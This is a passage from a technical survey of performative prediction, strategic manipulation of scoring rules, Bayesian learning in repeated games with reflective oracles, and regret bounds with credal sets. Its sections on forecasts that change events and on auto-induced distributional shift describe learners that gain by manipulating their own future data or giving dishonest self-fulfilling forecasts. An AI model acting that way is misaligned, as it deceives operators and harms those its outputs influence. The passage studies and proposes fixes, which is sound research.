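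Secrecy worked well here too. Among participants who didn't see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% among those who did. But each challenge lasted only a week, and a fraudster with 30 SIM cards would have longer to work out the formula. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income even without manipulation, so most of the error had other causes.

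The model overestimated the harm to the standard rule, predicting an error of 7.78 where the experiment found 4.64. The online appendix to the later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), suggests that the method works by avoiding rules prone to manipulation and may not need precise cost estimates. The researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how people would respond to payments. The respondents thought calls were about 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, but the experiment found they were about 14 times as costly. According to the model, a rule built on these guesses would achieve about four fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

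Retraining did badly in a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues in which half the population could manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule's squared error rose from 0.25 in training to about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining on the manipulated data cut it to about 1,500, but the next round took it back to 4,200. After a thousand rounds, the error was still alternating between about 8,400 and 1,100, while the robust rule's error was 6.9. The error alternates because each retraining shifts weight away from the behaviour that people are faking. They then stop faking it, so it looks informative again and the next rule relies on it.

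### When retraining settles

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and co-authors gave a general account of such feedback, which they called *performative prediction*. It also covers responses that involve no gaming. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that congests the fastest route by recommending it to everyone leaving a concert.

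Let θ stand for a model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. The *distribution map* D gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears once the operator deploys the model θ. A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on D(θ). It is *performatively optimal* if no other model θ′ has a lower expected loss on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ). A stable model resembles a ratifiable policy, since it is the best choice given the responses it produces.

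Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is much easier to check, because the operator only has to retrain on data collected under the deployed model and see whether the result is the same model. To check optimality, the operator needs to know how people would respond to every alternative model.

Repeated retraining finds a stable model if people respond weakly enough. Suppose two models are a distance r apart. The argument then needs three constants:

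- The data respond smoothly, so the two distributions differ by at most εr. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.)
- Moving the data by some amount changes the slope of the loss, as a function of the model, by at most β times that amount, here βεr.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. A change of βεr in the slope can then move the lowest point by at most βεr/γ.

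Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point. With ρ = 0.6, ten rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance.

The smoothness condition often fails because many institutions act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. The actual graduation rate jumps at that level. They also recall an example from the 2020 paper in which a jump means that no stable model exists. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (z − θ)², and the outcome z is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever,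 because each produces the opposite outcome.

Finding a stable model can be intractable even with smooth responses. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that the problem is PPAD-hard when ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. It is therefore in the same class as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the operator choose at random among several models. A mixture is δ-stable if its average loss is within δ of what the best single model would achieve on the data that the mixture generates. Suppose an online algorithm deploys a model in each of T rounds, receives a data point drawn from the distribution that model induces, and updates. If its external regret is R, a uniform mixture of the T models is R/T-stable. This holds for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one.

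The proof is short because external regret already compares the algorithm's total loss with that of one fixed model on the same data points. Dividing by T gives the definition of a stable mixture, except with the sampled data in place of the underlying distributions. The algorithm picks each model before nature draws the data point, so the sampling errors have mean zero whatever happened earlier, and they average out.

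Suppose the operator in the example with the jump retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest outcome. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. In an even mixture of 0.49 and 0.51, the first model produces a 1 and the second a 0, so each has a loss of 0.51², or about 0.26. The pooled data are half ones and half zeros, so the best single forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.01, although neither model is close to stable alone. For example, the best forecast on the data that 0.49 produces would be 1.

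This result is strong, but stability is a weak property because, like external regret, it ignores how people would have responded to a different model. Optimality is closer to policy regret, which accounts for that response. A lender that randomizes between models would also have to explain to two identical applicants why one was assessed by the stricter model.

### Fewer deployments, and a world that drifts

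With convex losses, R/T typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reaching δ = 0.001 could take around a million deployments. A platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), reduces the number of deployments to about d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters. Its algorithm repeatedly rules out part of the space of possible models and collects more data from each model it deploys. With ten parameters and δ = 0.001, it needs roughly 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

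There is also a proof that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is below 1/d. Seventy deployments would take a platform two or three years, which is conceivable. A model with a million parameters would need millions of deployments, so the reduction matters mainly for small models such as credit scores. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model, so the operator doesn't need to randomise.

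These guarantees treat the distribution map as fixed, but wages, prices and laws also change for reasons unconnected to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) suppose that a share α of the data comes from an outside source that may drift, while the rest responds to the model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the gap to the current stable model by (1 − α)ρ, so outside data can steady the process. If ρ is 1.4, retraining may never settle without outside data, but with α = ½ the factor is 0.7.

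Lee and Zrnic study retraining when the stable model changes from round to round. They bound retraining's total excess loss, relative to each round's stable model, by a constant times the initial distance to the stable model plus the total distance that the stable model travels. An operator can keep up with the stable model if it drifts slowly, but not if it jumps about. They also analyse methods for following the optimal model, which deliberately vary the deployed model to measure how people respond. The guarantee for these methods requires a model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying it to be a convex function of the model's parameters, which is a strong assumption.

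### Forecasts that change the event

A stable forecast, one that remains correct after people react to it, can have the largest expected error of any forecast. Suppose a widely read forecaster publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react so that the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The only stable forecast solves p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. If the outcome counts as 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

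| Forecast | Probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.2000 |

The only honest forecast has the largest expected squared error. Squared error is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't influence the event does best by reporting her true belief. Here her forecast does influence the event, and she does better by announcing 0 or 1. An extreme forecast differs from the event's resulting probability by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected error, but it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the unavoidable part of the error from 0.25 to 0.16.

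Retraining converges to the honest forecast, 0.5, which in this case is the worst model available. Starting from 0.9, successive forecasts are 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so ρ is 0.6, which comfortably satisfies the standard convergence condition. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to this forecast, the unique stable model.

Using a different standard score doesn't remove the incentive. Under log loss, announcing 0 or 1 risks an infinite penalty, so the best reports move inwards to about 0.17 and 0.83. The actual probabilities are then about 0.30 and 0.70.

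### Paying for honest forecasts

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether some other scoring rule can make honesty the best policy. It finds that the report with the highest expected score generally differs from the forecaster's belief. For events with two outcomes, proper scoring rules can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent forecast if the forecast's influence is bounded. No scoring rule can guarantee this for events with three or more outcomes.

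The two-outcome case is easy to follow for smooth rules. Each proper rule corresponds to a convex function G. A forecast p earns G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

G(p) + (q − p)G′(p).

For a fixed q, this is largest at p = q. If q depends on p, setting the derivative to zero gives

p − q = q′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

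The error in the best report is thus the influence of the forecast, q′(p), multiplied by a ratio that the designer controls. With G(p) = e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k. For the bank run, the best report is 0.65 and the true probability is 0.59 when k = 10. When k = 60, the best report is 0.525 and the true probability is 0.515.

The payments have two drawbacks. First, the difference between what the forecaster earns with and without a run is k·e^(kp), where p is the forecast. For k = 10, it grows from 10 at a forecast of 0 to about 220,000 at a forecast of 1. For k = 60, it grows by a factor of about 10²⁶, so a sponsor who scaled the payments down to afford the largest would offer practically nothing for accuracy about unlikely events. Second, an accurate forecast earns e^(kq), which rises with the probability of a run, so a forecaster who could cause a run by other means would profit from doing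 so.

A designer can also stop trying to reward the best total score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that criteria such as performative stability do favour self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, this means training the forecaster to match the observed frequency of runs while treating that frequency as fixed. The forecaster then ends up at 0.5, as it did with retraining, without any unusual payments.

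### Learners that gain by shifting their own data

Training a system to ignore its influence may not be enough if something else selects for influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. They built a simple test in which one action gives more immediate reward and the other improves the conditions the learner will face next. A learner intended to maximize only immediate reward should choose the first.

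Adding an outer training loop could change the result. The loop was population-based training, which runs several copies of a learner and periodically replaces the weaker ones with variants of the stronger. Copies that happen to improve their own future conditions score better over many rounds, so the loop can favour them even though no individual update rewards the behaviour. Some learners trained this way failed the test, as did some that used Q-learning. In a toy model of content recommendation, learners with a strong outer loop improved their scores by changing the mix of users.

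The same could happen with the bank forecaster. Suppose an operator runs many forecasters, each with its own bank and its own readers, and keeps those with the smallest errors. A forecaster stuck at 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.218, while one that has correctly learned 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. The operator would keep the first and might conclude that it had the better model. A company that chooses between recommendation systems by their results with live users selects in a similar way.

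Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each inherits conditions that another learner created. With this change, their learners passed the tests. For the forecasters, this would mean scoring each one on a bank whose depositors read someone else's forecast. If that forecast is 0.1, the probability of a run is 0.26, so the forecaster being scored does best to report 0.26. The method works only if no learner can affect the conditions it will later face, which is hard to arrange when all the learners serve the same public.

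### Whether to optimise through people's responses

The Kenyan rule and the dishonest forecast both come from anticipating how people will respond, but the first seems clearly more acceptable because a rule could reduce its error only by measuring income better. Participants in Nairobi could change their calls and texts, but their income stayed the same however the app scored them. Depositors' responses, however, affect whether a run happens, so the forecaster can reduce her error by making runs more or less likely.

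Lending involves both kinds of response. An applicant who sends fewer texts to get a better score from the algorithm is no more or less likely to repay. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a high predicted risk may lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A lender that optimised accuracy through this second response could improve its predictions by pushing doubtful borrowers into default, because their outcomes would then be easier to predict. It would be safer to anticipate the gaming but exclude the effect of the interest rate from what the model optimises.

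Refusing to optimise through responses also has drawbacks. The honest forecast of 0.5 leaves the bank with a 50% chance of a run, while a false forecast of 0 would reduce it to 20%. Squared error gives no reason to prefer a forecast of 0 to a forecast of 1, which would raise the chance to 80%. If the authorities want fewer runs, they need an objective that penalises runs, and they have to decide openly whether a misleading announcement is an acceptable way to prevent them.

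They could also weaken the forecast's influence, for instance by insuring deposits. If insurance reduced the response so that the probability of a run was 0.2 + 0.1p, the self-consistent forecast would be about 0.22. A forecaster scored by squared error would still do best with a slightly false report of 0.19, but would gain less than 0.001 by giving it.

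## Two Bayesian learners who model each other

When two Bayesian learners play against each other, each has a model of the other, whereas a depositor who reacts to a forecast usually has no model of how the forecaster learns. What each learner does depends on what it expects the other to do. The Bayesian guarantee helps a learner only if its prior gives some weight to the opponent's actual strategy, which depends on the opponent's prior. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a rich set of strategies, with priors over them, such that each player's prior gives some weight to the strategy the other actually uses.

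### When learning leads to equilibrium

Suppose two players repeat a game forever. A *strategy* (the game theorist's word for a policy) gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees all past actions and has a prior over the strategies the other might use. She plays whatever maximises her expected payoff under her beliefs, with later rounds counting for less. She doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs or assume that he is rational.

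Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses (a "grain of truth"), then the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict follows from the ln(1/w) bound on a single learner's excess log loss, where w is now the prior weight of the other player's true strategy. A player's best reply to accurate predictions is nearly a best reply to the other's real strategy, so when both players predict accurately and play best replies, they are close to equilibrium. The predictions become accurate only for histories that occur, so neither player learns how the other would have answered a move she never made.

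Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a small class of strategies. The strategy gₜ cooperates until round t and defects from then on, but if the other player defects earlier, it defects forever after. The strategy g∞ never defects first. Suppose the payoffs are the ones used for tit-for-tat (0.6 each if both cooperate, 0.2 each if both defect, and 1 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0), and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose also that each player gives g∞ a probability of ½, g₁ a probability of ¼, g₂ ⅛, and so on.

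In round 1, a player can defect, or she can wait by cooperating once and defecting in round 2. The other player cooperates in round 1 with probability ¾. If he does, waiting loses her 0.4 now but gives her a 5/6 chance of earning 1 instead of 0.2 in the next round. That chance is worth 0.6 after discounting, so she gains 0.2 overall. If he defects, waiting loses her 0.2. On average, waiting gains her 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10. The risk that he defects falls in each later round, so she always prefers to wait, and her best strategy is g∞. This strategy is in the class, so both players have a grain of truth. After five rounds of cooperation, each is 97% sure that the other will never defect first.

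Different priors can lead to a much worse equilibrium. If each player is 90% sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, both defect in round 9 and earn 0.2 per round from then on. The theorem covers this outcome too, because permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

The example depends on leaving out most strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out that it fails if tit-for-tat is added to the class (*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, 2016). If a player defects and her opponent then defects too, she may now want to cooperate once, in case he is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate again. No strategy in the enlarged class cooperates straight after the other player's defection, so her best reply can lie outside the class her opponent considers.

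### Nachbar's impossibility result

In matching pennies, even a very natural prior fails. Suppose each player believes the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. A player's best reply is then to show one particular side for certain, unless her estimate of the bias is exactly ½. Both players therefore follow fixed rules that switch between heads and tails, and neither prior gives any weight to such a rule. Foster and Young (2001) use a similar case in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* and note that the overall frequencies of heads and tails can still approach those of the Nash equilibrium. An observer who only counted heads would think the players had learned to play it. Yet in almost every round, each player gives a probability of about 50% to a move that the other is certain to make or certain to avoid.

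The trouble goes well beyond beliefs about coins. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considered players whose beliefs satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality. He showed that in many repeated games each of them chooses a strategy that her opponent was certain she would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this result. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate it as four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together:

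- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- Purity: every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class. The counterpart takes only actions that the original would take with a probability above some fixed ε.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

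Matching pennies shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match has a nearly best reply s in the class, as consistency requires. By purity, s has a deterministic counterpart d, and s makes each of d's moves with a probability above ε. By symmetry, the class also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite of what d would show. If her opponent used that strategy, she would learn to predict it and could win nearly every round. But d's move would lose every round, and s would still make it with that probability, so s is not close to a best reply.

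A similar argument against a deterministic learner relies on an opponent who computes the learner's next guess. In Nachbar's version, the contradiction arises as soon as the player's beliefs are broad enough to include such an opponent, whether or not one exists.

Wyeth and colleagues state the result only for games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action in a single round. They also assume that the most a player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than she could get by replying to a known action. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, so Kalai and Lehrer's example doesn't contradict the result.

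Learnability may also be too strong a requirement. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many games to which Nachbar's result applies, including coordination games, where the players want to make compatible choices. His reply is useful for games in which players share interests, but less so for games like matching pennies.

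### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young assume that neither player knows the other's payoffs, but they put no restriction on what the players believe or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows only her own tastes, and for now neither thinks beyond the current round.

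One player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If A strictly prefers one side, she is certain to show it. If B predicts her well, he knows this and is also certain to show one side. But whichever sides they show, one of them would do better by switching. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises and the other expects it.

A rational player randomises only if two actions are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B expects A to show heads with a probability of 12.7%. B will randomise only if his tastes satisfy

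0.127·u(buy cone) + 0.873·u(eat chips) = 0.127·u(drink coke) + 0.873·u(buy shake),

where u is the value B places on each outcome. The left side is what he expects from heads and the right side what he expects from tails.

B's forecast can depend only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible histories, so he can have at most that many different forecasts. If his tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game, the probability that they satisfy any of a million exact equations is zero. The same is true in every later round, so at least one player predicts badly in every round.

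James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players who look ahead, but only when the underlying game is zero-sum and all its equilibria use every action. Before play starts, chance adds a small independent amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution that both players know. Then, with probability one, play does not come close to equilibrium and at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of her forecasts does not go to zero.

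The proof for patient players supposes that both predict well over a long stretch of rounds. Each can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs nearly cancel, so neither can expect much more than zero. If A were almost certain to show heads in some round, B could foresee this, win that round and toss a fair coin afterwards, which would give him more than this limit allows. Both players must therefore randomise throughout the stretch, so A must be indifferent between showing heads in all of those rounds and showing tails in all of them. If the stretch is long enough and we shift all of A's payoffs for heads by the same amount, she is indifferent for at most one size of shift. A random draw of the payoffs produces that shift with probability zero.

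The argument relies on perfect rationality. A player who ignored a difference of a thousandth of a cent could keep tossing her coin, and the theorem would not apply to her.

### Asking an oracle about itself

Another difficulty is that if two players' programs simulate each other, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. Benya Fallenstein and co-authors introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015 to avoid this regress. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone.

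A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program can toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is greater than p, and no if the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer yes with any probability. This happens only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p or the program may run forever without an output.

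Leike and colleagues test this on a program designed to cause a contradiction. The program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always outputs 1. The oracle can avoid the contradiction only by answering yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, the borderline case where random answers are allowed. If the oracle instead answered yes 40% of the time, the program would output 1 with a probability of 60%, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time.

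Random answers also explain why consistent oracles exist. A table can list, for every possible question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. Running all the programs with this table determines how often each outputs 1, and those frequencies determine which answers the rules permit. For each question, the rules permit only yes, only no, or any probability of yes. As the table changes gradually, the permitted answer never jumps straight from yes to no, because every mixture of the two is permitted at the crossing point. This is the kind of continuity that Kakutani's theorem needs, so some table must be consistent with itself, much as some policy must be ratifiable in a continuous Newcomblike process. Because there are infinitely many questions, the argument needs a more general version of the theorem. If the oracle had to answer yes or no with certainty, the permitted answer would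 jump, as Death's choice of city did when he used a threshold.

This kind of fixed-point argument doesn't show how to find the table. Leike and colleagues add a search procedure that approaches one. At stage 10, for example, it considers tables for the first ten questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/1,024. It runs each program for ten steps and checks whether the answers break a rule. If they don't, the procedure moves on to eleven questions and finer probabilities. If it reaches a dead end, it backtracks. Because each stage has finitely many options, the procedure makes only finitely many significant changes to any given answer, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

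### A class that contains its own best replies

The solution to the grain of truth problem is the class of all strategies that a program can follow with access to one fixed reflective oracle. If a program might run forever, the oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities, so every program yields a complete strategy. The class contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat and the strategies gₜ. Since one can list the programs, a prior can give each positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class also contains a strategy that serves as the mixture.

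The best reply to this mixture must also be in the class. A program with access to the oracle can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but that isn't enough to choose between them. If two actions have exactly the same value, no estimate ever settles which is better, and the program would go on comparing them forever. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a second program that outputs 1 with probability

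(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2,

where V(a) and V(b) are the values of the two actions, between 0 and 1. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If V(a) is 0.7 and V(b) is 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the player chooses a. In a tie, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal.

If the players know which game they are repeating, all the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now hold. Leike and colleagues said in 2016 that convergence followed immediately, but they gave no full proof. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, construct the class of strategies explicitly and prove the result. They also drop the earlier claim that each player must know the others are Bayesian, and allow more than two actions. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up close to tossing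 fair coins, although the theory doesn't require a Bayesian to randomise.

### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give the example of two Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing what the game is, or even that they have an opponent. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins the rest. Either could win every round if it changed its play and the other didn't. But each has a dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter constructed, so neither experiments, and both correctly predict the results of their current play.

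Thompson sampling provides the missing exploration because the player keeps acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior. It has to follow each hypothesis long enough to cover most of the future it cares about. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, 22 rounds cover 90% of the discounted future and 44 rounds cover 99%. The required share rises towards 100% over time, so the player has to follow later hypotheses for longer.

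If every player uses Thompson sampling over the oracle class, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best reply approaches 1 in any computable game. This holds even if the game doesn't repeat and the players don't know how many others there are. But the players don't learn what would happen after histories that never occur. The result compares each player with the best it can do from its current position, so a player that has already fallen into a trap can meet the standard.

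### How the construction avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the oracle class because the class violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the more likely action of the t-th program on a list of all programs, and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, say in position 50, and the two strategies are certain to differ in round 50. The strategy Wyeth and colleagues describe therefore has no deterministic counterpart in the class, so the step from s to d in Nachbar's argument fails. The losing strategy built from d then need not be in the class either.

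Foster and Young's result doesn't apply to the oracle setting because payoffs there must be computable. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing one. Each theorem therefore covers payoffs that the other excludes, so the two are compatible. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle determines how to complete programs that never finish. This gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value, so the players can randomise.

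The escape from Foster and Young's result seems the more fragile of the two. It requires an exact tie between the values of the players' actions, which only the oracle can arrange, even though computers do store payoffs as computable numbers. A program that estimated each action's value and took the higher one would break the tie with the slightest error. An approximation would instead have to copy the probabilities of the oracle's answers.

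### What the oracle costs

No reflective oracle is computable, but some are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. The program might output 0.5 for a billion steps and then move to 0.9, and the user can't tell at any stage whether such a change is still to come. By contrast, an ordinary approximation has a known error, so someone who has calculated π to ten digits knows how far off the result could be. Leike and colleagues correctly say that a computer can approximate their strategies "arbitrarily closely", but a designer would have no rule for when to stop the program.

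All players must also use the same oracle, and many are possible. In the earlier coordination game, the players get 2 each if both choose a and 1 each if both choose b, so choosing a is better if the other player does so with probability above one third. Suppose both players run a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself chooses a with probability above one third, and chooses a if the answer is yes. One consistent oracle always answers yes, another always answers no, and a third answers yes a third of the time. If one player uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they choose differently and get nothing.

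Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It also seems reasonable for an agent that predicts its own future actions, since only one agent is involved. Separate companies building separate learners would need something like an agreed convention for choosing among predictions whenever several are consistent.

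### What a bounded learner can use

The lesson of this work for a learner that runs on a real computer is that mutual prediction isn't contradictory in itself. Contradictions arise when predictions or replies have to be certain, and disappear when both can be probabilities. That favours learners that randomise between nearly equal actions over those that always take the one with the highest estimate. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of roughly this kind. They play approximate best replies to a current hypothesis about their opponents, test it often against recent play, and adopt a new one when it fails.

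The oracle results give no useful estimate of how long learning takes. A common prior gives a program of n bits the weight w = 2^(−n). An opponent whose shortest program is a megabyte, or 8 million bits, then starts with a weight of 2^(−8,000,000). Under the bound ln(1/w), the learner could predict this opponent no better than a coin toss for 8 million rounds, even if the opponent were deterministic. Thompson sampling would need longer still, because it has to learn the game as well.

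An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. The two players who defected in round 9 satisfied every condition of the theorem, yet in each later round they earned only a third of what they could have. A designer who wants cooperation has to choose priors that favor it, but someone else usually chooses the other player's prior.

A bounded learner facing another of similar size will usually lack a grain of truth, because it can't run the oracle and its hypothesis class will seldom contain a complete description of its opponent. It may still learn a narrower fact, such as that the opponent never defects twice in a row, and choose actions that do well against any opponent with that property.

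## Regret bounds when hypotheses describe only part of the world

A learner that can't fully describe the people around it can still use hypotheses that describe part of what they do. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to clean, cook and move things among people. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for describing the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. People are harder to predict, partly because they may react to what the robot did earlier. A hypothesis can therefore give exact probabilities for the objects and only a range of possible probabilities for the people.

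### Credal sets and the maximin value

Such a range is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. When the learner takes action a, the outcome comes from some distribution in M(a), but M does not specify which. By convention, "nature" chooses the distribution, and it may choose differently in every round, react to the whole history and do whatever harms the learner most. An environment is *consistent* with M if, after every history and for every action a, the distribution of outcomes lies in M(a).

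Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel by lift or through a busy corridor, and earns 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The lift has a known success rate. In the corridor, success depends on whether people step aside. The table shows the probability of success under two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Lift | Corridor | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
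| Obliging | 0.7 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 |

Under a hypothesis M, the value of an action is the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows. The *maximin value* of M is the highest of these values across all actions. Regret against M over T rounds is T times this maximin value, minus the learner's expected total reward in the worst environment consistent with M.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If people always step aside with probability 0.85, both rows of the table are true, and a learner with low regret against both must average at least about 0.8. Appel and Kosoy note that the learner's reward must be at least close to what the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. Realizability is a much weaker assumption here, since the class needs only one true hypothesis and that hypothesis can be vague. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true, but it usually guarantees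 very little.

### Why not compare with the best action in hindsight?

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that external regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed action, is not well defined here, because nature chooses an outcome only for the action the learner took. If the robot took the lift one day, nothing determines what would have happened in the corridor that day.

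Even where the comparison makes sense, low regret may be unattainable. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* with a game like a combination lock. Each episode has H steps. At each step, the learner is in one of two states and chooses between two actions. The right action depends on the current state and on one bit of a secret string, which stays the same in every episode. The opponent, whose moves the learner can't see, draws a new random string for each episode that determines which state follows a right action and which follows a wrong one. The states therefore look like coin flips and reveal nothing about the secret string. Only the reward at the end is informative, and a high reward requires all H choices to be right.

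With H steps per episode, the learner is in effect searching among 2^H combinations. Over K episodes, its regret against the best fixed policy is at least of order √(2^H K) or K, whichever is smaller. Regret therefore grows in proportion to K for roughly the first 2^H episodes, which is about a million episodes when H is 20 and about a trillion when H is 40.

The maximin value avoids the problem by lowering the benchmark. If the opponent also redrew the secret in every episode, any policy would open the lock with a probability of only one in 2^H. No policy can guarantee more than that, so a learner that never opens the lock has almost no maximin regret. Similarly, no learner can have low policy regret against an opponent that punishes its first action forever, but a hypothesis that allows such punishment guarantees no reward. Kosoy accepts the weaker benchmark in order to assume very little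 about nature.

### Balancing reward against information

The learner must earn rewards while learning which hypotheses are true. In 2021, Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how hard it is to do both with a given class of ordinary hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy extend the coefficient to credal sets.

They first need a measure of how far a hypothesis is from the learner's current estimate. Suppose the robot estimates that people step aside with probability 0.8. The mixed hypothesis allows anything from 0.6 to 0.9, so data that match the estimate can never count against it. The distance from the estimate to the hypothesis should therefore be zero. The reverse distance should be positive, because the hypothesis allows 0.6 and the estimate doesn't. Appel and Kosoy define the *asymmetric distance* from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

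D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of (min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)).

This is the largest distance from any member of Ψ to its nearest neighbour in Φ. D(μ, ν) is the Hellinger distance, whose square is ½ Σ(√μᵢ − √νᵢ)², summed over the possible outcomes i. In the example, the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is 0, and the distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is about 0.16.

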